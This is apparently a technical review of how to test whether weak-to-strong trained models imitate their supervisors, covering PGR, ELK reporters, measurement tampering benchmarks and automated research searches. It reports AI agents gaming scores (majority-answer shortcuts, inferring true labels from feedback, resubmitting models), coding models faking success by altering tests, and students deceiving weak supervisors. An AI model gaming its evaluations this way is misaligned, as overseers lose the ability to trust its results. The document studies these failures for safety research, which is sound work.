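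Students gained more on tasks where they started less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this was due to differences in accuracy. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the student's initial accuracy, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but was still statistically significant. They suggest that a supervisor whose mistakes differ from the student's has more of what they call complementary knowledge to teach it.

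The correlation is weak evidence of which reporter the students became, because the gain is measured from the student's starting point, not from the supervisor's accuracy. On average, the students began at 75.1%, 4.1 points below their supervisors, and gained 7.4 points. Students that became exact copies of their supervisors would have gained 4.1 points on average, more than half as much. A copy would also tend to gain most where the two models had differed most, if the supervisor was more accurate.

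Goel and colleagues dropped several weaker supervisors because some students became less accurate after training on their labels, so the results mostly cover supervisors whose labels helped their students. They also found that similarity depended mainly on the task and varied little between pairs of models, so some other property of the tasks might explain both the similarity and the gains. They acknowledge that they haven't established causation.

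### Knowledge the ceiling model lacks

A student can learn more than the ceiling model knows, because the supervisor may know things that the strong model doesn't. Goel and colleagues gave this explanation for the students' 42.2% accuracy on questions where only the supervisor was right. They propose a higher ceiling that counts a question as answerable if either model gets it right. This raises the average ceiling from 86.3% to 89.2% and lowers the students' PGR from 0.46 to 0.33.

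This higher ceiling is hard to reach, since a student would have to know which of the two models to believe on every question where they disagree. Part of it may also be due to chance. Goel and colleagues found that around 10% of predictions can change when they train the same model on a different half of the true labels. If 10% of a ceiling model's yes-or-no answers change but its accuracy stays the same, the new version correctly answers about 5% of the test set that the old version got wrong. That is more than the 2.9% of the test set that only the supervisor got right.

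The students did much better on these questions than on those that both models got wrong, where they were right only about 12% of the time. That is consistent with the students having learned from the supervisor. But a question that a small model can answer is also likely to be easier, so a retrained ceiling model might do better on it too. Training a second ceiling model on different true labels and testing it on the same questions would check this. If it also gets around 42% of them right, the supervisor need not have taught the students anything.

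Goel and colleagues also made the split on the questions that the students had trained on, which neither the supervisors nor the ceiling models had seen. These are the students' accuracies where the other two models disagreed:

| Which model was right | On the student's training questions | On new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the supervisor | 59% | 42.2% |
| Only the ceiling model | 56% | 71.9% |

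Of the supervisor errors that the ceiling model avoided, the student repeated 44% on its training questions and 28% on new questions. So some of the copying seems to have come from memorizing particular labels, which can't carry over to new questions. Goel and colleagues describe the students as falling back on their initial leanings when questions are new. Testing a student on its training set would therefore exaggerate how well it had learned to predict its supervisor in general.

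### Wrong answers in the answer key

All of these measurements assume that the ground-truth labels are correct. Wrong labels do particular damage because they collect in the supervisor-error set. When the supervisor correctly answers a question whose label is wrong, the question is counted as a supervisor error.

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions (3%) have the wrong official answer, and that the supervisor's measured accuracy is 90%, which gives it 100 apparent errors. If the supervisor answered all 30 mislabelled questions correctly, they would make up 30% of those errors. If the mistakes in the answer key were random, mislabelled questions would make up about 28%. In the random case, a student that knows the right answer to every question would have a measured E of 0.72 and an R of almost 1, so it would appear to repeat more than a quarter of its supervisor's mistakes.

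The problem is worst with accurate supervisors. For a supervisor with a measured accuracy of only 60%, the same 30 questions could make up at most 7.5% of the supervisor-error set. These questions would also look like shared difficulty, because the supervisor, student and ceiling model would all be marked wrong on them. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, the supervisor and the ceiling model both missed 10.8% of the test questions. If 3% of the official answers were wrong, those questions could account for over a quarter of this group.

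Dividing by E* removes much of the distortion, as long as the ceiling model learned the truth. In the 90% example, a perfect ceiling model would also score 0.72, so the perfect student's E/E* would be 1. But if the mistakes in the answer key are systematic, the ceiling model's training labels probably contain them too, and it may learn to reproduce them. E* could then rise to 1 while the perfect student's E stayed at 0.72, so a student that had learned the truth instead of the key's mistakes would look as if it had imitated its supervisor.

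An answer key written by another model is especially risky. Goel and colleagues asked nine language models to judge, without reference answers, whether other models' free-form answers were correct. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. If such a judge supplied the "true" labels, a model could score well just by sharing the judge's mistakes.

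The best remedy is to recheck by hand the questions the supervisor got wrong, of which there are only 100 in the 90% example. The checkers should not see the models' answers, since they could easily accept a wrong answer that three models agree on.

### A second supervisor

A further control, suggested here, would be to train a second supervisor of the same kind on a different set of examples with true labels and never show its answers to the student. Both supervisors should have difficulty with the same sorts of questions. If the student errs only because questions are hard, it should match the two supervisors' errors about equally often, but if it has copied its own supervisor, it should match that supervisor's errors more often.

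Questions that only one of the supervisors gets wrong are the informative ones. Suppose each supervisor makes 100 such errors on a 1,000-question test. A student that repeats 60 of its own supervisor's errors and 35 of the stand-in's has probably learned some of its supervisor's particular mistakes. If it repeats about 35 of each, there is no sign that it has.

The stand-in would also provide a better baseline than zero for E. Some of a supervisor's errors are accidents of training, so another model that knows no more can still get those questions right. If retraining the supervisor changes 10% of its answers but leaves its accuracy at 79.2%, the new version corrects about 5 of the 20.8 percentage points of error, for an E of 0.24. Against that baseline, the students' E of roughly 0.41 in the experiment by Goel and colleagues would be weaker evidence that the students know more than their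 supervisor, although it is closer to the ceiling models' 0.48 than to the stand-in's 0.24.

A clean result on this test would not rule out imitation. Two supervisors of the same kind may share systematic errors, and a student that had learned those errors would match both equally. Using a different kind of model as the stand-in would help only if it made different mistakes from the supervisor. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that the more capable ones tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

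## Testing on hard cases the supervisor cannot judge

A researcher can calculate supervisor-error accuracy, E, only if the supervisor makes errors on the test set. People who label only the cases they understand may make none. The same problem arises in the diamond vault example, where the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only in a case like the hacked camera.

### How little an ordinary test set can show

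Suppose the two reporters give different answers on a share q of the test points. On all the other points they are both right or both wrong, so those points add equally to their accuracies. On a yes-or-no question where they differ, exactly one of them is right. If the translator is right on a share a of these disagreements, its accuracy minus the imitator's is

$$q \cdot a - q \cdot (1 - a) = q(2a - 1) \leq q$$

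With more than two possible answers both reporters may be wrong, but the difference still can't exceed q.

In a test of 1,000 questions with q = 0.01, ten questions are disputed. If both reporters get 890 of the other 990 right and the translator also gets all ten disputed ones, the translator scores 0.90 and the other reporter 0.89, each with a standard error of nearly 0.01. With about 7,500 questions per reporter, the difference would be twice its standard error. But the main problem would remain, because a translator that knew slightly less about everything would also score 0.89. PGR doesn't help either, because a supervisor who is right on 99% of the questions is probably more accurate than the ceiling model, which leaves no gap to recover.

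On the ten disputed questions alone, the translator scores 10 and the imitator 0. The remedy is therefore to build a test set mostly from such questions.

### Easy training questions, hard test questions

The simplest way to build such a test is to train a model on easy questions with correct labels and test it on hard ones. Burns and colleagues did this with chess puzzles in an appendix to their 2023 paper. The website Lichess rates each puzzle on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, treating every attempt as a game between the puzzle and the person. The researchers trained models on correct moves from puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300, and tested them on all puzzles and on those rated above 2000.

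On average over the whole test set, the trained models beat untrained ones, even when they had trained only on puzzles rated below 800. That average doesn't show where their advantage ended. The improvement often extended well beyond the training range, up to a rating of 1500 or more, but on puzzles rated above 2000 the trained models did about as well as untrained ones or slightly worse.

High accuracy on the hard puzzles would have suggested that the models had learned to give the best move they could find. Low accuracy doesn't prove that they imitated anyone, because the training labels contained no mistakes to copy. They may have learned to pick the sort of move that solves easy puzzles, or the training may not have improved the skills that hard puzzles need. Comparing their wrong moves with the moves that weak players choose in the same positions would help show whether they imitated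 such players. The ratings are also an imperfect guide to how hard the puzzles were for the models, since they cover a whole sequence of moves and the models had to find only the first.

Language models gave much better results on questions from school and university. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, introduced a score called supervision gap recovered (SGR):

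$$\text{SGR} = \frac{A_{\text{easy}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{hard}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. The first is for a model trained on easy questions, A_hard is for one trained on hard questions, and A_none is for one not trained on the task. If these models score 48%, 50% and 40%, SGR is 0.8. SGR uses the PGR formula with the untrained strong model as the baseline. Hase and colleagues chose this baseline because an untrained strong model can be far more accurate than a trained weak one. The chess models would have an SGR of about zero on hard puzzles, if training on hard puzzles helps at all.

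Hase and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on science questions, general-knowledge trivia and arithmetic word problems. They put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and sorted the questions by six human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. SGR was between 70% and 100% on every measure. For college-level science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

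Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples may lead a model to answer from its internal representation of what is true, which would make it a direct translator. A high SGR rules out a student that predicts the answers of someone who knows only third-grade science. But the training data didn't distinguish such a person from a professor, who would give the same answers to third-grade questions. The researchers could mark the college questions only because experts had already answered them, so a student that predicts what an expert would say gets the same score as one that reports the truth.

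A high SGR could also have more ordinary explanations. The hard questions may have been in the model's pretraining data, which Hase and colleagues could not rule out. The hard training sets were small, with ten examples in a prompt or 160 for fine-tuning, so a larger set might have raised A_hard and lowered the SGR.

**Hard for whom?** Later results are less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models had answered them. Their method comes from educational testing and gives each model j an ability θ and each question i a difficulty β, so that

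$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. Kordi and colleagues split each dataset into ten equal bins of rising difficulty, fine-tuned models on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped less as the difference in difficulty between the bins grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

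Human measures of difficulty hardly matched this ranking. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one mathematics dataset and −0.08 on another. So the two studies measure different things, and the human measures are more relevant here because people won't be able to judge the answers. But even a truthful student will fail on questions that are hard for models, so the most informative questions are hard for the supervisor and easy for the student.

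The training method may also explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several methods on problems such as planning, where models trained on three-step plans and were tested on five-step ones. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on the harder problems.

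### Real and faked success

Questions can also be hard to judge because something has interfered with the evidence. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the vault problem into an experiment of this kind. In measurement tampering, an AI system interferes with several measurements at once so that a failed task looks successful. For example, a coding model might alter the tests for its own program so that they always pass. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post introducing the work, calls measurement tampering probably the most important and tractable class of ELK problems.

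Each example in the four datasets has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. In one dataset, the text is a short Python program that creates a vault with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" then change the vault, and three measurements check its shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one of the faked cases, the protector overwrites the functions that report the shine and the description, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, so all three measurements are still positive.

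The training data have a trusted part, where the measurements always match the outcome, and an untrusted part, where they may not match and the researchers withhold the outcome. In the vault data, 10% of the untrusted training examples are fakes, in which every measurement is positive but the diamond is missing. Roger and colleagues raised this share to 40% in the test set.

They then scored each technique only on examples where every measurement was positive. The score is an AUC, which here is the probability that the technique rates a random real success higher than a random fake. A reporter that predicted the measurements with complete confidence would rate both kinds equally and have an AUC of 0.5.

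Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault data. On a dataset of programming problems, where the fakes are faulty functions that pass all their tests, no technique came close to matching a probe trained on true outcomes. A third dataset has stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and may deceive the auditor instead. Probes trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they rated fakes above real successes. According to Roger and colleagues, some feature that separates real from fake success pointed in the opposite direction from what the probes learned on the trusted stories.

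A high AUC suggests that a reporter does more than predict measurements, but doesn't prove it. A reporter that only predicts measurements might be slightly less confident whenever something odd happens in the program, and so give the fakes lower ratings. An anomaly detector could also get a high AUC. One of the more successful techniques trains a probe to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, then treats the most unusual examples as the most likely to be fake, without learning whether the diamond is there.

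The vault test can't distinguish a reporter that tracks the diamond from one that tracks tampering, because Roger and colleagues excluded the test cases in which tampering had taken place but the diamond was safe anyway. They did this on purpose, since either kind of reporter could be used to remove an AI's incentive to tamper. A test of whether the reporter is a direct translator would need to include those cases.

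In some of the stories, the AI really does make the money, but by hacking, forgery or identity theft. These stories are a good safeguard against another shortcut, because a reporter that reacts only to criminal-sounding language would wrongly mark them as fakes.

### Two sets of answers in one model

The tampering benchmarks show how well a technique separates real from fake, but they don't include a known imitator for comparison. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) supplied one in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training models to answer in two ways. A quirky model answers correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and makes a systematic error when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so Bob calls 37 + 45 = 92 true and 37 + 45 = 82 false. Training each of eight base models on each of 12 datasets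 produced 96 quirky models.

The reporter in this experiment is a linear probe on the model's activations. In the most demanding test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probe on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's prompts and tested it on the hardest quarter in Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so the training labels match both. In Bob's prompts the two differ, so a probe that learned to predict the model's output will give Bob's errors, while one that learned what the model represents as true will still give correct answers.

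Mallen and colleagues calculated a form of PGR from AUCs. For the floor, they used a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, which had an average AUC of 0.53 against the truth on hard questions. For the ceiling, they used a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, which averaged 0.87. The best probing method reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. Without the jump in difficulty, it recovered 89%.

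They also calculated the AUC on only the questions where Alice and Bob disagree. On these questions, an AUC of 1 means that the probe always matches Alice, and 0 means that it always matches Bob. The q in the earlier bound is 1 on this set, so the two reporters can differ as much as possible.

PGR was erratic on two datasets where the floor and ceiling were nearly equal. On a task about book authors, both were 0.64, and one probing method had a PGR of −14.59. On the other nine datasets in the comparison, the best method's PGR ranged from 0.40 to 0.92, so some of its results were weak despite the good average.

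Probes on the models' middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but some on later layers matched the model's output instead. Researchers can therefore get either reporter from the same model, depending on which layer they probe. Mallen and colleagues chose the layer by how well each probe did on the kind of question it was trained on, so they didn't need Bob's hard questions to choose it.

A high score here is good evidence that the probe isn't predicting the model's output. It doesn't show that the probe tracks truth, because Alice is always right, so a probe that had found "what Alice would say" would score just as well. Telling the two apart would require questions that Alice gets wrong.

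Mallen and colleagues also trained anomaly detectors on Alice's easy questions, to flag prompts where the model's answer might be untrustworthy. The best detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of 0.95. But every normal example contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well just by detecting that the name was missing.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, removed this shortcut by using 16 names for truthful characters and 16 for error-prone ones. They trained the detectors on four of the truthful names and tested them on names left out of that training. Detection improved on only one task, and in many cases it got much worse.

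Johnston and colleagues also split the results by whether the two characters would give the same answer. For Llama 3.1, one detector had an AUC of 0.81 where the answers agreed and 0.77 where they differed. It therefore recognised the error-prone character at least as well when that character was right as when it was wrong. That may be what an anomaly detector should do, since a faulty rule is still faulty when it happens to give the right answer, but it is different from detecting whether the answer is true.

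Their data had another flaw that could affect any easy-to-hard test. In the science dataset, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. A reporter that had learned to say "true" would fail on almost every hard question without imitating anyone. Researchers should check the balance of answers among the easy and hard questions before interpreting the score.

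### When something else stands out more than the truth

A reporter may also pass a hard test because the truth happened to be the most prominent feature in the data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes the usual results too optimistic, and they built datasets in which another feature is more prominent than the truth.

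One dataset pairs a right solution with a wrong one for each mathematics problem. The researchers marked one solution from each pair at random. In the first version, the prompt says that a character agrees with the marked solution. In the second, the marked solution has extra punctuation, and in the third, its verbs are in a different tense. The mark is unrelated to correctness, so a reporter that follows it will be right about half the time.

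Canavan and colleagues tested a range of methods, including a probe trained only on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. Performance fell most with the most prominent mark, the character's agreement. On a set of political statements, most methods identified a statement's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the statement was true. No method was reliable, and combining easy labelled data with methods that need no labels solved only part of the problem.

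A high score on these data would be stronger evidence of direct translation than a high SGR, because the reporter would have had an easy substitute for the truth and not used it. The version with the agreeing character comes closest to the human simulator problem, since a reporter that fails there is repeating someone else's opinion. However, these mathematics tests used an 8-billion-parameter model that answered without written reasoning. A more capable model might represent the truth more prominently, but perhaps people's opinions too.

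### What the strong model knows and the weak one doesn't

A researcher can also look for hard cases in an existing test set instead of writing new ones. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained a weak and a strong model on true labels to pick the less harmful of two chatbot replies. They count a question as within a model's knowledge if the model gives the right reply a probability of at least 0.75. The hard cases are the questions where the strong model meets this threshold and the weak one doesn't. This group resembles the one in the experiment by Goel and colleagues where the ceiling model was right and the supervisor wrong, but it also includes questions where the supervisor picked the right reply with a probability below 0.75.

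High accuracy in this group would suggest that a student trained on the weak model's labels reports what it knows. Yang and colleagues were interested in a more specific danger, that a student with a second, conflicting goal might behave badly only where its supervisor can't tell. They trained one student on the weak model's labels alone and another with a conflicting goal added. In one version, the extra goal rewarded the student for preferring the harmful reply. In a more realistic version, it was to be helpful. They then collected the questions that only the first student got right and calculated

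$$\text{deception score} = \frac{\text{newly wrong answers where the strong model knows and the weak one doesn't}}{\text{all newly wrong answers}}$$

In the reward-modelling experiments, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the smallest supervisor. The scores rose as the difference in ability between the student and supervisor grew.

Yang and colleagues treat any positive score as a sign of deception, which seems too strong. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 test questions are in the group and the second goal spoils answers at random. About 30% of the newly wrong answers would then be in the group, giving a score of 0.3 even if the student had no tendency to exploit the supervisor's ignorance. The researchers checked the effect of the group's size for one supervisor and found that the deception score grew faster than the group as the students became more capable, so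 size probably isn't the whole explanation.

The student's confidence could explain much of the rest. In reward modelling, the student learned from the supervisor's probabilities, which are often close to 50% when the supervisor doesn't know the answer. A student trained on such labels is likely to be unsure as well, and a second goal can easily change an unsure answer. A fairer test would match questions inside the group with questions outside it on which the first student was equally confident.

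Two further results count against the simplest forms of this explanation. The pattern persisted when the student saw only which reply the supervisor preferred, without probabilities, and when Yang and colleagues kept only correct, confident labels. They suggest that the student might still infer what its supervisor knows from the kinds of examples that remain, but they haven't shown that it does.

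The result is even harder to interpret when the students have no second goal. Yang and colleagues compared students trained on weak labels with strong models trained on true ones, and again found that as the students got larger, more of the lost answers fell among the cases the supervisor cannot judge. They acknowledge that wrong labels on these cases could be the cause. The students would then simply be imitating the supervisor's errors, without needing to recognise where it is ignorant.

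### What the researcher has to know in advance

E requires no theory of how the supervisor fails, because the true labels reveal the errors. Most of the hard-case tests do require one, because somebody must describe what the supervisor cannot judge and then produce cases of that kind. For the vault data, Roger and colleagues wrote 76 templates by hand for actions that could involve tampering. Yang and colleagues could avoid this work only because they had true labels for the whole test set.

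In the 10,000-question example, the careless rater's imitator had an E of 0.75. A researcher who knows which kind of flaw the rater misses can write 200 new programs that contain it. The imitator will get all 200 wrong, while a translator with 90% accuracy will get about 180 right.

But if the rater also misses a second kind of flaw that the researcher doesn't know about, the 200 programs give no information about it. An ordinary test set with reliable labels would contain some of these errors at their natural frequency, mixed in with the slips, and they would lower E slightly. The researcher can therefore combine the two methods by reading through the supervisor's errors on an ordinary test, looking for patterns, and writing new test cases for each pattern.

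A student that passes this test may still be imitating someone better informed than the rater. If it predicts the verdict of a person who knows about the first flaw but not the second, it will judge all 200 programs correctly. Only programs with the second flaw would reveal this. Christiano and colleagues raised the same counterexample for the vault.

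## What happens when methods are chosen by their score

A PGR of 0.9 is weaker evidence about a student when it is the best of a hundred scores than when it comes from the only method tried. Choosing the method with the highest PGR means choosing the one with the highest student score, S, and luck and shortcuts can raise S without making the student imitate its supervisor any less.

### Luck and shortcuts

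Suppose a researcher tries 100 training methods that all produce students with a true accuracy of 0.75. With W = 0.60 and C = 0.90, each student's true PGR is 0.5. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.014, and the best of 100 independent results will typically be 2.5 standard errors too high. The best-scoring student would appear to have an accuracy of 0.784 and a PGR of 0.61. The effect is usually smaller in practice, because students tested on the same questions tend to score too high or too low together.

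The risk is greater when each score guides the next attempt. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, warns that overfitting grows with the length of the search if the same data guide the search and decide the winner. But *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) found this kind of overfitting easy to limit. Agents searching for good models on eight datasets learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best, and they did as well as agents that saw full scores.

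Such limited feedback also gives a mathematical guarantee. If an agent makes at most m attempts on n test questions, then for the model that sets the j-th new record,

$$|\text{measured accuracy} - \text{true accuracy}| \leq \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}, \qquad N_j = \binom{m-1}{j-1}$$

Here N_j counts the possible histories of "better" and "not better" up to that record, and δ_j is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 5,000 questions, 50 attempts and at most seven records, the seventh record's measured accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy with 95% confidence. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, a 4.7-point error in accuracy changes PGR by 0.24.

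Bertran and colleagues also gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the agent's method did more than 10% better on those data than on fresh data. The advantage disappeared when a new agent rebuilt the method from a very short description. Rebuilding is a good check for luck, but it wouldn't catch a shortcut like "choose the most common answer", which fits in a very short description and works just as well when rebuilt.

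Shortcuts are also more likely to turn up in a long search. Suppose 1% of the methods that leave a student imitating its supervisor still score above 0.9. A researcher who tests one such method has a 1% chance of being misled. If the methods are independent, a researcher who tests 100 has a 63% chance of finding at least one that scores above 0.9. With the careless rater from the earlier example as supervisor, a search could reach a score of 0.86 just by removing the rater's haphazard errors.

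In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about automated research in general. They give PGR as an example of a measure that people designed and AI agents now optimize. They point out that people still have to judge whether a higher score reflects real progress, and they expect optimization to concentrate the remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them.

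### Nine agents and a PGR of 0.97

The PGR of 0.97 that Anthropic announced in April 2026 came from a search of this kind. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the experiment. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The researchers chose this pair because the gap between the two models was large, the supervisor did better than chance and each training run took less than two hours.

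There were three tasks, each with two possible answers per question and a second test set of a different kind from the training data:

| Task | Training and ordinary test data | Second test set | PGR of the agents' best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two chatbot replies is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 | 0.97 |
| Whether a mathematics solution is right | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.94 |
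| Whether a program is right | Easier TACO problems | Harder TACO problems | 0.47 |

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods on the same task. The search took five days, or 800 agent-hours, and cost about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion and shared its findings and code with the others. Without the separate suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

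The agents had no access to the true labels. To test a method, an agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. Agents could do this as often as they liked, so Wen and colleagues write that "essentially our test set is a validation set". They found that limiting submissions prevented gaming only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of search. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still gamed the score.

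Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93:

| PGR | What the method does |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | Looks for a truth-like direction in the strong model's activations without using labels, gives more weight to supervisor labels that match it, then adjusts the student until its choices are confident and don't depend on the order of the two replies |
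| 0.78 | Estimates where the supervisor is likely to be wrong, and corrects its labels using the strong model's own preferences |
| 0.75 | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the strong model's internal representation of them |
| 0.68 | Trains on the labels the supervisor is most confident about, then on all of them |
| 0.62 | Replaces the supervisor's labels with predictions from partly trained students, and makes these less certain where the student learns little |

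The method that scored 0.93 relies least on the supervisor, because it heavily discounts any label that conflicts with the direction it has found. This makes imitation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A student that always prefers the longer reply, or always predicts the supervisor's choice, could also be confident and unaffected by the order of the replies. Canavan and colleagues found that methods without labels can follow features like these instead of the truth.

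The methods that scored 0.75 and 0.62 rely more on labels that the student learns easily. This should remove random errors but may keep systematic ones. The method that scored 0.78 models the supervisor's errors during training to correct them. How much the finished student imitates its supervisor then depends on which errors the method missed.

Some agents raised their score without solving the task. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the supervisor. On the programming task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others repeatedly kept the luckiest training runs or used the returned scores to infer some of the true labels. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, which none of the researchers had predicted.

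The shortcuts on mathematics and code also worked on the second test sets, so changing the test data didn't expose them. E wouldn't have exposed them either, because a student that picks the most common answer will correct many of its supervisor's errors and often disagree with it, even though the student is neither a translator nor an imitator. Only problems where the most common answer is wrong would reveal its strategy. Wen and colleagues ran the main search on the chat task because it was harder to game.

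The PGRs of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code come from tasks the agents had not used in the main search. They are good evidence that the best method does more than exploit the chat data, especially as 0.47 was twice the human baseline. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained answers, which were much weaker on code. Wen and colleagues allowed the methods' settings, but not the methods themselves, to change for the new tasks, so these scores may also reflect a little selection.

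The trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, improved accuracy by only half a point, which was within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues, it tested the method that had scored 0.78, so it is little evidence about the one that scored 0.97. Anthropic's announcement nevertheless calls the tested method the agents' "most effective", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's results had vanished in production. Wen and colleagues suspect that the method failed because they asked the model for its own preferences in too simple a way, and the answers were too weak to correct many labels.

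### What 0.97 shows about the reporter

A score of 0.97 shows that the student was almost as accurate as the ceiling model, and the rise from 0.23 is too large to be luck in choosing among methods. The score doesn't show which questions the student got right. Wen and colleagues report PGR but not agreement, R or E. They also omit W, S and C, which would at least set a lower limit on E. If the supervisor's accuracy were 0.65 and the ceiling model's 0.85, a PGR of 0.97 would mean that the student corrected at least 55% of its supervisor's errors. With accuracies of 0.75 and 0.80, the minimum would be only 19%.

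The chat task is further limited because its true labels are themselves judgments, made by people or models, about which reply is better. A student that predicts those judgments would score as well as one that reports which reply really is better. At most, PGR could show here that the student doesn't imitate the small Qwen model.

To show even that, Wen and colleagues would need R and E for both the student and the ceiling model on new questions, and ideally a comparison with a stand-in supervisor. The most direct test would be to rerun the winning method unchanged with a supervisor whose systematic error the researchers had chosen. If the student could easily have learned that error but avoided it as reliably as the ceiling model does, this would be strong evidence that the student no longer reports its supervisor's answers. No test of its outputs can rule out that it still represents those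 answers internally.

### What the 2023 researchers held out

Burns and colleagues also checked their students against true labels many times while developing their methods. As a precaution, they held out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks throughout the project. They therefore measured their high PGR with the confidence loss on a student they had not used to choose the method, and partly on tasks they had not used either. Wen and colleagues held out tasks but tested their best method on only one pair of models.

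Holding out tasks and models doesn't protect against choosing a method that works only for one kind of supervisor error. In both studies' main experiments, small fine-tuned models supplied the labels. The confidence loss did well with these supervisors, but its average PGR was close to zero when Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's answer in the prompt. A search that used only small fine-tuned supervisors would not have revealed this failure.

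### A similar score for safety training

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used a similar score in a study of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. For each benchmark, they calculated the share of safety headroom that training closed:

$$\text{closed fraction} = \frac{\text{trained model's score} - \text{untrained model's score}}{1 - \text{untrained model's score}}$$

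If training raises a model's score from 0.40 to 0.70, it closes 0.5 of the gap to a perfect score. This formula is like PGR, with the untrained model as the baseline and a perfect score as the ceiling. The study has no weak supervisor, so the result can't show whether a student imitates one. It is still informative about choosing methods by their score, because it included measures that the agents couldn't optimize.

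Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to raise the combined score on three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark hidden from the agents and used it to choose among the leading methods. They acknowledge that this made it a validation set, so they ran a final test with Petri, an automated audit in which one model tests another, and did not use its results to select anything. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that 82% of the gap was closed for deception on the benchmarks the agents optimized. Chen and colleagues note that these figures are biased upwards because each is the best of roughly 150.

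Searching on a single benchmark gave much worse results. One team searched using only a prompt injection benchmark, in which a model must ignore instructions hidden in the data it processes. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two other benchmarks meant to measure the same weakness.

Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always bring a better audit. On deception, where lower audit scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the figures were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the improvement on the audit came by the middle of the leaderboard, but Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each problem, too few to tell whether progress had then stopped or just slowed.

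They also flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

### Rules for a search

A method chosen by its score needs to be tested on whole tasks that were held out of the search. A different test set for the same task isn't enough, as the shortcuts on mathematics and code showed. Searching on several tasks at once also helps, because a trick that works on only one of them then raises the combined score less.

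A method chosen by its score should be tested on models that weren't used to choose it. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a paper on testing agents that operate computers, a coding agent looked for ways to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32. Over 34 attempts, its average error on the six models used in the search fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the researchers had withheld, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. When the score is PGR, both the supervisor and the student should be new, since a method may depend on the particular behavior of either one.

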